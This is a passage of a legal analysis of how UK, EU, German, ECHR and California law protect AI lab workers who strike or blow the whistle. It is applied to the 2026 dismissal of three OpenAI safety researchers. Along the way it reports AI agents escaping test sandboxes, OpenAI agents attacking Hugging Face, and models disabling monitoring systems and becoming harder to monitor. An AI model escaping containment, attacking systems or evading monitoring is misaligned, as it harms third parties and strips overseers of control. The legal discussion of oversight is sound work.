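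The prevailing view in Germany, which dates back to a newspaper strike in 1952, is that political strikes are unlawful. Printers had stopped work to influence a bill on works councils, and most of the courts that heard the publishers' claims ruled against the union. The European Committee of Social Rights, a treaty body, has criticised Germany's limits on strikes. For now, AI researchers who went on strike to make the German parliament slow AI development would risk dismissal, but they could demonstrate for the same purpose in their own time.

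German staff might have a better chance if they struck over safety staffing. In 2015, a Berlin court refused to stop a nurses' strike for minimum staffing levels at the Charité hospital, although the employer argued that staffing was a business decision. Researchers could similarly demand a minimum number of people to monitor dangerous tests.

### Union organising at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's London staff are trying to win union recognition, mainly because of the company's military work. In May 2026, 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union members there who voted backed the move. The vote did not cover all staff, as the company pointed out to Fortune (2026). Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, a public conciliation service, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*.

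*Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the talks did not settle the matter, and that on 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. A union official said that management had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise", while Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith. On 1 December, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that staff would vote soon and that the union would represent 1,200 of them. Earlier reports had put the number at about 1,000.

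Google has also agreed to let another union, Prospect, speak to its staff across the UK (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). The agreement, which came days after new rules on union access to workplaces took effect, does not give Prospect the right to bargain for staff.

A DeepMind researcher of Palestinian origin claims that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its work for Israel. Google disputes this, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*, a Croatian report that cites the Guardian.

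Winning the ballot would not give staff control over what DeepMind builds. The unions asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and LBC reports that bargaining would not cover business strategy or corporate governance. The organisers also want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, but Google would not have to grant it. To get it, the organisers would need to persuade the company or hold a lawful strike.

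## When do UK and EU law protect disclosure to the press or public?

British law can protect a worker who tells a newspaper about a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law. EU law can protect her only if she reports a breach of EU rules, although the EU's AI Act now makes it a breach to leave some dangers unaddressed. Under both, she is usually expected to go to her employer or a regulator first, with exceptions for the gravest dangers. In the US, by contrast, *Tides v. Boeing* rules out any protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act for disclosures to the press.

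### What a British worker can report

Britain's rules are in Part IVA of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which Parliament added in 1998. Under section 43A, a protected disclosure must meet the definition of content in section 43B and go to a recipient permitted under sections 43C to 43H.

A disclosure's content qualifies if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, damage to the environment, danger to "the health or safety of any individual", or deliberate concealment of any of these. The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to this list from April 2026, according to the government's *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet*.

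Danger is a separate ground for protection, so the worker does not have to identify a broken law. "Any individual" includes members of the public, and the danger can arise in Britain or abroad. A Google DeepMind researcher in London could therefore report a dangerous training run in an American data centre. If she reports a breach of law instead, she can be wrong about the law as long as she reasonably believes that the legal duty exists. The Court of Appeal held this in 2007, as Barnett explains in *Whistleblowing Kraus v Penna* (2007).

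The employee has to disclose information, and a bare accusation may not count. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal required enough factual content that the disclosure could show one of the listed wrongs. "This run is reckless" would probably fail that test, but "The run starts on Monday, although the agents escaped in two of our five tests" should pass.

Tribunals have to consider the worker's own state of mind. In *Elena Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited t/a Jenner's* (Employment Appeal Tribunal, 2026), an accountant told her firm that a subcontractor who reviewed her work was disqualified from being a company director, and the firm dismissed her three days later. The first tribunal rejected her claims, partly because it thought she was pursuing a private dispute. The appeal tribunal held that the first tribunal should have asked whether she genuinely believed the disclosure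 was in the public interest, whatever her motive, and whether someone in her position could reasonably believe that. An AI researcher who dislikes her manager can therefore still make a protected disclosure, but she needs evidence. In *Dr Therese Mary William v Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust*, also in the Employment Appeal Tribunal, the claimant lost because she had no reasonable belief that her disclosures tended to show a danger to anyone.

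How much the worker must prove about the employer's reasons depends on what the employer did. A dismissal is automatically unfair only if the disclosure was the sole or principal reason for it. Bibescu lost on this point because the tribunal found that the firm had dismissed her mainly for poor work. For lesser reprisals, such as a demotion, it is enough that the disclosure had more than a trivial influence on the employer. British law is therefore less favourable to a dismissed whistleblower than the American contributing-factor standard.

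### Can a small chance of a huge harm qualify?

Section 43B covers disclosures about people whose health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The leading case on the word "likely" is *Kraus v Penna* (2003), in which a consultant had warned a client that its redundancy plans might break employment law. The Employment Appeal Tribunal rejected his claim because "likely" requires more than a possibility or risk of a breach, according to the Law Gazette's *Public interest disclosures*. The tribunal took the word to mean probable, or more probable than not. In 2007 the Court of Appeal overturned a different part of *Kraus*, on whether the legal duty had to exist.

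Section 43B refers to people being endangered, not to people being hurt. Passengers in an aircraft with a cracked wing are in danger even if it would land safely nine times out of ten. On this reading, a researcher needs only to believe that her company is exposing people to a real danger, or probably will. If the catastrophe itself had to be probable, the law would exclude most warnings from AI safety researchers, including any from someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent.

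This seems the better reading, because a worker who had to wait until deaths were more likely than not would often speak too late. An employer would answer that every activity carries some risk, and that a remote possibility is not a danger just because the harm would be enormous. The courts have not set a minimum probability. A 5 per cent estimate based on failed containment tests would probably qualify, but a one-in-a-million estimate based on a thought experiment probably would not, even though a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people equals 8,000 expected deaths.

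The word "likely" matters more if the danger has not yet arisen. A researcher who warns about a model her company might build next year would have to reasonably believe that the company will probably build it and endanger people by doing so. She could argue for a lower threshold, because the House of Lords read "likely" as "could well happen" in a 2009 disability case, *SCA Packaging v Boyle*. That case concerned a different statute, so she would be safer assuming *Kraus* applies.

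### From the employer to the newspaper

The conditions become stricter as the information travels further from the employer.

| Section | Recipient | What the worker needs besides the right content |
|---|---|---|
| 43C | The employer, or another person responsible for the problem | Nothing more |
| 43D | A lawyer | She is seeking legal advice |
| 43F | A prescribed person, such as a regulator | Reasonable belief that the matter is within its remit and that the information is substantially true |
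| 43G | Anyone, including the press | Reasonable belief in substantial truth, no personal gain, one of three further conditions, and a reasonable decision to disclose |
| 43H | Anyone, including the press | Reasonable belief in substantial truth, no personal gain, an exceptionally serious failure, and a reasonable decision to disclose |

Section 43E adds government ministers, but only for workers whose employers ministers appoint.

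Section 43C also covers a report made to an outsider through a procedure the employer has authorised. If Anthropic's agreement to share information with METR counts as such a procedure, an employee in London who used it to report a danger would have the same protection as if she had told her manager.

Section 43G protects a worker who goes to a newspaper only if she meets one of three conditions. The first is that she has already reported substantially the same information to her employer or a prescribed person. The second is that she reasonably believes her employer would punish her for reporting to either, perhaps because it dismissed colleagues who raised similar concerns. The third is that there is no prescribed person for the matter and she reasonably believes her employer would conceal or destroy evidence if she told it.

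The tribunal then decides whether going to the press was reasonable. It considers who received the disclosure, how serious the problem is, whether the problem is continuing or likely to happen, any duty of confidence the employer owes to someone else, and how the employer or regulator responded to an earlier report. It also considers whether the employee followed the company's procedure. A researcher who waited two months for an answer about a continuing danger is in a much better position than one who called a reporter an hour after emailing her manager.

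Section 43H removes the three conditions if the failure is "of an exceptionally serious nature". The official guidance, *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, does not define that phrase, but a credible danger of mass death must be among the clearest examples. The failure must actually be exceptionally serious, and the worker's belief that it is will not be enough. A tribunal that thought the danger was unrealistic could therefore reject a sincere worker's claim.

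She must also reasonably believe that her allegations are substantially true. This requirement is easier to meet if she alleges that the company ignored failed tests than if she alleges that its next model will kill everyone. Under section 43H, the tribunal must pay particular attention to who received the information. Disclosure to an outside evaluator with technical staff and a duty of confidence would be easier to justify than a post on social media.

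### Who can receive a report about AI?

A prescribed person is a regulator or other body that the government has listed to receive reports on particular subjects. The UK has no dedicated AI regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for one in July 2026 and said the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026).

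The government added several bodies to its list, *Whistleblowing* (2023), on 2 June 2026. One was the Security Industry Authority (SIA), which regulates private security firms and announced the change in *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place* (2026). The AI Security Institute may not be on the list, so an employee would be wise to check the current entries before sending the institute anything confidential.

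The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, may be a better choice. Its remit as a prescribed person includes dangers to the public from people's work. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also requires employers to avoid exposing the public to health and safety risks, so far as is reasonably practicable. A researcher could argue that an unsafe training run at a London laboratory breaches this duty. She could not make that argument under American workplace law. The regulator might think AI is outside its expertise, but she would need only a reasonable belief that the matter was within its remit. According to the government's list, she can also go to her Member of Parliament.

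### Contracts and confidential documents

Section 43J voids any agreement between a worker and her employer, including a settlement agreement, to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. If a disclosure to the press meets section 43G or 43H, the company therefore cannot enforce a confidentiality or non-disparagement clause against it. It is less certain whether section 43J covers share agreements. An American parent company often grants shares to its British subsidiary's staff, and it could argue that the share agreement is not one between "a worker and his employer".

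British courts also recognise a public-interest exception to the duty of confidence. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1985), two former employees gave the *Daily Express* internal documents that cast doubt on the accuracy of a police breath-testing machine. Although the company had done nothing wrong, the Court of Appeal allowed the newspaper to publish because inaccurate readings could lead to wrongful convictions. An AI lab employee who leaked evidence that a safety test was unreliable could use the same argument against a claim for breach of confidence.

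The law protects a worker's disclosure more than the way she gathered her evidence. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a technology teacher broke into his school's computer system to show that it was insecure, and then told the head teacher. The Court of Appeal held that the school had disciplined him for the break-in and not for the disclosure. An engineer who bypasses access controls to prove that a model's weights are badly protected could lose her case for the same reason. Part IVA also does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, such as some leaks of official secrets.

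### What the EU directive covers

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) sets minimum standards that each member state must put into its own law. It covers breaches of EU rules in areas such as product safety, public health, consumer protection and network security. A breach can be an unlawful act or an act that defeats the purpose of the rules. A worker may report a reasonable suspicion about a breach that has happened or is "very likely to occur".

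The directive does not treat danger as a separate ground, but member states may go further. Ireland protects reports of danger to anyone's health or safety without a separate public-interest test. *Whistleblowing Law and Practice* (Lewis, Bowers and colleagues, 2020) explains that Irish law broadly follows the British structure. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Dublin, so their staff there may have broader protection than colleagues in other EU countries.

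The directive protects more people than most laws in this field. Besides employees, it covers the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, job applicants, former workers and contractors' staff. A worker can report a breach at another organisation she deals with through her job, so an evaluator's employee could report a lab she tests. The directive also protects the organisation she works for, and it lists early cancellation of a contract for services as a form of retaliation. An evaluator in Europe might therefore have a claim if a lab ended its contract in retaliation, which it would not have under Grassley's bill.

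The worker can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. If she shows that she reported and then suffered harm, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove "duly justified grounds" for its action. She is not liable for disclosing trade secrets if she reasonably believed it necessary to reveal the breach. That rule covers reports to officials and public disclosures that meet the directive's conditions, so it is much broader than the American immunity. No contract or arbitration clause can waive these rights. However, the directive does not override laws on classified information or excuse someone who committed a separate crime to get her evidence.

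### How the AI Act turns some dangers into breaches

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the Act. This protection began on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Before then, a worker had to connect her report to another area of EU law, such as product safety.

The most useful provisions for a safety researcher are the duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*, developers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Systemic risks include foreseeable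 harm to public health or safety that could spread widely, and the Act sets no minimum number of deaths.

Suppose a company releases a model in Europe without safeguards after learning that the model can help someone design a pathogen. A researcher can report the failure to mitigate that risk as a breach of Article 55. She must believe that the breach has happened or is very likely to happen, but she need not believe that anyone is likely to build the pathogen. This removes much of the difficulty that *Kraus* creates in Britain.

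The company's best defence would be that the model was not yet on the European market, because the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before that point. But Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that arise from a model's development, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run. The researcher therefore has a reasonable argument if the company plans to sell the model in Europe, but a weaker one if it plans to use the model only internally.

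Under the Commission's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, one sign of a healthy attitude to risk is that a developer does not retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks. This applies even without a breach, but an employee would find a voluntary code harder to enforce than a statute.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, launched an online reporting tool in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members of AI developers can use it, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026).

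A worker can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. The office can ask her follow-up questions and tell her what has happened to her report through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The inbox should make anonymous reports more useful, because officials often cannot act on a technical allegation without asking for more detail.

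A report to the AI Office counts as an external report under the directive, so it has the same protection as a report to a national authority. People who used the AI Office's whistleblower tool in its first eight months did not have that protection for breaches of the AI Act. The Commission acknowledged the gap and pointed to the tool's encryption, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. Encryption does not hide a worker's identity from an employer that can guess who knew about the problem.

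### When EU law allows public disclosure

Article 15 of the directive protects a worker who goes public in any of these circumstances:

- She reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit. An authority has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.
- She reasonably believes that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
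- She reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or would have little prospect of success, for example because someone might destroy evidence.

Human extinction and the release of a model's weights on the internet would both be irreversible, so an employee who fears either can argue that she does not need to wait. The word "may" also means that she does not have to show that the danger is certain.

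An employee would find it harder to argue that the authorities could do nothing, because since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, demand information from them and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. But the AI Office might not be able to act over a weekend.

The directive may not protect a worker who sends a private message to an outside evaluator such as METR, because the message is not an internal report, a report to an authority or a public disclosure. It would count as an internal report if METR ran the company's internal channel, which Article 8 would allow. Otherwise, a worker in Berlin who met the conditions of Article 15 might be safer publishing her concern than sending it confidentially to experts. British law avoids this result because section 43G covers disclosure to anyone.

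### The six criteria of the European Court of Human Rights

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 states, including the UK and every EU member. Article 10 protects freedom of expression. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the court applied it to the head of the press office at the Prosecutor General's Office, who had given a newspaper two letters that suggested political interference in a criminal case. Moldova had violated his rights by dismissing him. The court set out six criteria for deciding such cases:

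1. whether the worker had another effective channel
2. whether the information was authentic
3. whether the worker acted in good faith
4. how strong the public interest in the information was
5. how much harm the disclosure did
6. how severe the penalty was.

In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights applied its whistleblowing criteria to a private company's secrets. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC and gave a journalist 16 documents about the tax affairs of multinational companies. The tax arrangements were lawful. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000, and the Luxembourg courts thought that the harm to PwC outweighed the value of the disclosure. The European court disagreed by 12 votes to five, holding that the public interest can extend to lawful but reprehensible conduct and to matters that raise a debate about possible harm to the public. AI safety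 staff can cite *Halet* when no law forbids what their employer is doing.

The Convention imposes duties on states, so an employee cannot sue a company under it directly. But national courts must protect free expression when they decide disputes between private parties. In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights found that German courts had failed to balance a nurse's rights properly against her employer's when they upheld her dismissal. She had filed a criminal complaint about understaffing that she said endangered elderly patients. In *Gilham v Ministry of Justice* (2019), the UK Supreme Court relied on the Convention to extend Britain's whistleblower protection to a judge.

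### A warning about an imminent training run

Suppose a researcher in London learns on a Thursday that her company will start a training run on Monday in which agents will have internet access. Similar agents escaped their sandbox in the company's tests. Her manager tells her that the executives know and have decided to continue. She gives a newspaper the test results and the run's start date.

A court would first ask why she did not go to an authority. She could answer that none was likely to stop the run by Monday. That answer would be more convincing if she had written to the Health and Safety Executive, her MP or the AI Office on Thursday evening, which would have taken almost no time. The manager's reply would help show that further internal complaints were pointless.

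The test results are authentic if she copied them accurately, but her conclusion that the run is dangerous is a forecast. In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), a doctor who had accused a colleague of killing patients lost his case because he had not checked the paper records, which would have shown he was wrong. The researcher should therefore check whether the company fixed the sandbox after the tests. If she could easily have checked and did not, she could lose on this point even if every document she leaked was genuine.

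The public interest would be very strong, since agents that escape could attack hospitals or power grids. The harm to her employer depends mostly on how much she reveals. A court might well accept the harm from bad publicity and a delayed run. If she also revealed the model's architecture, or a security flaw that criminals could use before the company fixed it, she would do much more damage without making her warning clearer. Her good faith would be hard to dispute unless she had sold her story or was working for a competitor. Dismissal is a severe penalty and would discourage her colleagues from speaking, which counts in her favour.

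She would have a good case on these criteria, and probably under section 43H as well. Her earlier complaint to her manager would let her use section 43G if a tribunal decided the danger was not exceptionally serious.

If she worked in Paris, she would also have to identify a breach of EU law, most likely a failure to mitigate systemic risk. Article 15 also requires the danger to be imminent or manifest, and a training run that starts on Monday does not necessarily pose a danger that day. A risk that agents could escape during training easily meets this test. If she fears only what the model will do after its release next year, she would have to rely on the risk of irreversible damage, and a court might ask why she could not wait three months for the AI Office to respond.

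### Do these laws reach staff employed in the United States?

These laws rarely protect someone who lives and works in the United States. Section 43B covers dangers anywhere in the world, but the worker must have a sufficiently strong connection with Great Britain and its employment law. Lewis and colleagues discuss this test for people who work abroad. An OpenAI engineer in San Francisco would not meet it merely because the company has a London office or because the danger threatens British people. A London employee on a six-month posting to California would probably meet it.

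An American employer cannot avoid these laws by writing US law into the contracts of its European staff. British tribunals apply the Employment Rights Act whatever law the contract names, and EU rules preserve the mandatory protections of the country where an employee usually works. It may be harder to hold individual American executives liable. In *Foreign and Commonwealth Office v Bamieh* (2019), a prosecutor posted to Kosovo could not bring whistleblowing claims against her colleagues there, because their dealings with her had too little connection to Britain.

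The AI Act applies to American developers that sell models in Europe, so an engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool to report a breach. But if her employer found out and fired her, an American court would almost certainly apply American law. Neither SB 53 nor the immunity in federal trade secret law covers reports to foreign regulators. She would be safer reporting anonymously and leaving out trade secrets, or sending the evidence to the California attorney general instead.

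## How would these laws apply to actual dismissals at AI labs?

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. Their best legal argument is probably under California's SB 53, based on what they told people inside the company. Their contact with outside evaluators was probably not a protected disclosure, even if OpenAI had authorised it. Whether they would win depends on facts that the two sides dispute and no court has examined.

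### The sequence of events

Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. These descriptions come from *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter the three published after their dismissal. The account below follows the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, except where another source is named.

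- July and August 2026: OpenAI let METR investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face and named Korbak to the team working with METR. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, to help analyse the logs.
- August: Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a proposal, similar to one by Greenblatt, that AI companies should agree not to adopt designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.
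- 1 September: The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking.
- 9 September: The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI how it had assessed the effect of such changes on its oversight of agents.
- Later in September: OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff questioned several employees and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. On some of the phones they saw that messages to Greenblatt on the app Signal were set to disappear.
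- 1 October: OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings, on the date given by Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.
- 8 October: The three published their letter. It asked OpenAI to keep working with outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor models, and to set clear rules for staff who deal with outside safety organisations.
- 9 October: OpenAI published a reply defending the dismissals.

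*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) points out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but a voluntary accord gives employees no rights.

### What each side claims

OpenAI first said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams. Its reply of 9 October, which Financial Express reprints, alleged a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company later alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no public details.

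| Subject | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with METR and Greenblatt | They broke clear policies on sensitive information. Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason. | Talking to METR was Korbak's job, and Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt. None of them gave confidential information to outsiders. |
| The executive's email | The company had no problem with Wang's access itself. | OpenAI told Wang this was why it dismissed her. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes. |
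| Warnings about monitoring | They were not the reason. OpenAI encourages such debate. | Korbak believes they were the reason for his dismissal. |
| Other misconduct | There was a wider pattern and a serious breach of trust. | OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had mishandled. |

The researchers also deny being The Information's source, and Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to it. They say that rumours about a shared board-level memo have circulated inside OpenAI but that nobody raised the memo with them.

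Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have found a further breach and never told the researchers what it was. They would then be right that they had no chance to answer, but in an at-will state an employer generally doesn't have to give them one.

### Did SB 53 protect their internal warnings?

OpenAI's headquarters are in San Francisco, so California law probably applies. SB 53 covers only staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, which can include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Korbak had studied why Astra-class models were harder to monitor, and Balesni worked on alignment evaluations, so both should qualify. Wang probably qualifies too, if her safety cases dealt with such incidents.

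Balesni posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki probably counts as a permitted internal recipient under the act. Whether a single board member would count is less certain, because directors normally exercise authority together.

OpenAI could argue that Pachocki already knew about the problem, but this would probably not defeat the claim. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a bartender had complained to a nightclub's owner about unpaid wages. The California Supreme Court held that the state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, can protect a report to someone who already knows about the violation. A court would probably read SB 53's similar wording the same way.

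OpenAI has a better argument about the content of the warnings, because SB 53 requires warnings to contain information about a specific danger or a breach of the act. A proposal that companies should avoid certain designs is mostly a policy argument, but test results showing that people can no longer detect sabotage in a particular model's reasoning would be information about a danger.

The researchers would also have to connect the loss of monitoring to an incident that meets SB 53's threshold for casualties or damage. They could point out that OpenAI used its agents' written reasoning to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They could then argue that if a more capable model's reasoning were hidden, its agents might escape and attack a hospital network before anyone noticed. OpenAI would answer that poor monitoring only makes a danger harder to see. The researchers' argument seems persuasive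 for a model already in use but weak for a design that nobody has built.

OpenAI's statements could help show that the dismissed employees' belief was reasonable. According to the Office of Senator Blumenthal, the company acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor and more likely to try to evade monitoring. The Hans India reports that OpenAI also disclosed two cases in which its models had disabled monitoring systems, though that disclosure would help less if it came after the employees' warnings.

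If the researchers had reported internally that OpenAI had broken its published safety framework, they would not need to argue about casualties. They do not describe such a report in their letter, although their internal messages might contain one.

A warning from two OpenAI employees probably fits SB 53 better. According to a House Democrats' letter that Constantin describes, they told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The warning concerned something OpenAI was already doing, so the danger would be easier to call specific.

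### Does it matter that talking to METR was Korbak's job?

Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 lists outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures. Korbak's messages to METR and Balesni's to Greenblatt were therefore probably not protected, whatever they contained.

An at-will employer may dismiss someone for doing what it asked, unless a law forbids its reason. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Even if OpenAI authorised the contact, that alone would not give him a legal claim. His statement could help him prove that OpenAI's stated reason was a pretext, provided that he also made a protected report inside the company.

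Section 1102.5 protects disclosures even if making them is part of the employee's job, while SB 53 has no such wording. OpenAI might therefore argue that SB 53 doesn't protect Korbak's internal reports, because reporting risks is a routine part of a safety researcher's work. A court should reject that argument. SB 53 covers only people whose job is to deal with these risks, so it would protect almost nothing if it excluded reports they made as part of that job.

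The limits of any permission to talk to Greenblatt could be hard to establish because he had several roles. He was working for METR on the Hugging Face logs, but he was also Redwood's chief scientist and had written his own proposal on model design. OpenAI could have authorised Korbak to discuss the logs with him without authorising anyone to discuss Astra's architecture. Balesni says OpenAI allowed him to talk to Greenblatt about the proposal and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. A written record of that permission would be important evidence.

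Korbak's dispute may be about how he communicated. He says he used both OpenAI's internal Slack and Signal, and that disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. No whistleblower law gives employees a right to message an evaluator on an unapproved app.

Section 980 of the California Labor Code generally forbids employers from asking employees to reveal personal social media, which it defines to include text messages. An employer may ask for material it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct, so OpenAI could probably justify asking for the chats with Greenblatt, but a request to look through a whole phone would be harder to justify. Even if OpenAI asked for too much, that would not make the dismissals retaliation for a safety warning.

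### The executive's email

OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's inbox for recruiting. She says she asked the company to remove that access nearly a year before her dismissal, and that it never did. Her phone combined the executive's emails with her own, so she could not tell whose email she was opening.

Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing the inbox. Hindustan Times reports that the company's spokeswoman later said it had no problem with the access itself. Both statements could be true, because OpenAI might have objected to how she used the access, but a lawyer would ask the company to explain the difference. The mailbox logs might show whether she opened one sensitive email or many, and her request to the IT department should have a date.

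Even if the logs fully supported Wang's account, she would still need to show that she had made a protected report. In her public statements, she mainly says that AI development is moving too fast. Her SB 53 claim seems weaker than Korbak's unless she also gave her managers information about a particular danger or breach. However, OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her may be easier to disprove.

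### Was any of this concerted activity?

Balesni wrote his proposal with colleagues, so it was concerted activity, but the National Labor Relations Act also requires a connection with their interests as employees. The current National Labor Relations Board would probably see the proposal as an argument about OpenAI's product instead. Korbak's authorised work with METR is also unlikely to qualify, because he was acting for his employer. If Wang could assign or direct other people's work, she might be a supervisor, and the Act does not protect supervisors.

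Wang also signed "Pacing the Frontier" and coined the word "pacing" in the sense the letter used. But 394 OpenAI employees signed it, by the researchers' count, and OpenAI endorsed it. To show that her signature contributed to her dismissal, she would need evidence that set her apart from the other signatories, such as an executive's complaint about her role in promoting the letter. The same evidence might support a claim under California's law on political activity.

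The letter of 8 October cannot have caused the dismissals, because the researchers wrote it afterwards. But it suggests a safer way for colleagues still at OpenAI to protest. They could petition OpenAI to reinstate the three, or to state clearly what staff can be dismissed for. Such a petition would have a much better claim to protection than one about model design, because it would concern job security and discipline, provided that the signers were not supervisors.

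### What evidence would show pretext?

The outcome would probably depend on internal documents that neither side has published.

| Evidence | Would suggest pretext | Would suggest an independent reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rules in August and September | No rule covered this contact with evaluators | A rule clearly forbade it and the researchers knew |
| The Signal and Slack messages | They contain only what OpenAI had authorised | They reveal Astra's design or other secrets |
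| Treatment of other employees | Colleagues who did the same thing kept their jobs | OpenAI dismissed people who had raised no concerns |
| Messages between executives | Executives complained about the safety warnings | Executives discussed only the leak |

The researchers' letter says that OpenAI was still developing internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. If so, the company may struggle to show that every relevant policy was clear. But a general duty to protect trade secrets could have applied throughout, and OpenAI's whistleblowing policy already treated unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct.

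The timing gives each side some support. Korbak says he had been raising concerns about monitoring for months, and the dismissals followed a summer in which those concerns became embarrassing for OpenAI. But the company could answer that it tolerated his warnings for months and acted only after investigating a leak. thezvi quotes a post in which Korbak said he was "very happy" to be allowed to criticise OpenAI, which the company could cite as evidence that it did not punish criticism.

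If the researchers proved that a protected warning contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Disappearing messages could make this harder, because OpenAI may be unable to prove what the messages contained. The company could still win by showing that it always dismisses people who use hidden channels to discuss sensitive work with outsiders.

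OpenAI might not need to be right about a leak. In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), an age discrimination case, the California Supreme Court said that an employer's true reasons need not be wise or correct if they are not discriminatory. By the same reasoning, dismissing someone because of an honest mistake about a leak would not be retaliation. But OpenAI would need to show that it believed there was a leak and would have dismissed the employees for that reason alone.

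### Inquiries and lawsuits since October

No charge, lawsuit or settlement by the three had been reported by early December. This is weak evidence about the strength of their case. They have until about 1 April 2027 to file a charge with the Labor Board, and generally three years to sue under section 1102.5. They could also be in private arbitration or have settled confidentially.

In their letter of 29 October, led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas, the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They requested answers to their 11 sets of questions by 13 November. A letter from members of Congress, unlike a subpoena, does not oblige a company to answer.

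The investigation behind California's 16 November lawsuit over OpenAI's agents could matter to the researchers, although the lawsuit itself makes no employment claim. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

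Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to punish an employee because it believes she "may disclose" a violation to a government agency. If OpenAI had dismissed the two men partly because it feared they would talk to state investigators, they could have a claim even if they had contacted nobody. There is no public evidence that OpenAI had this motive.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

OpenAI dismissed researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner had worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

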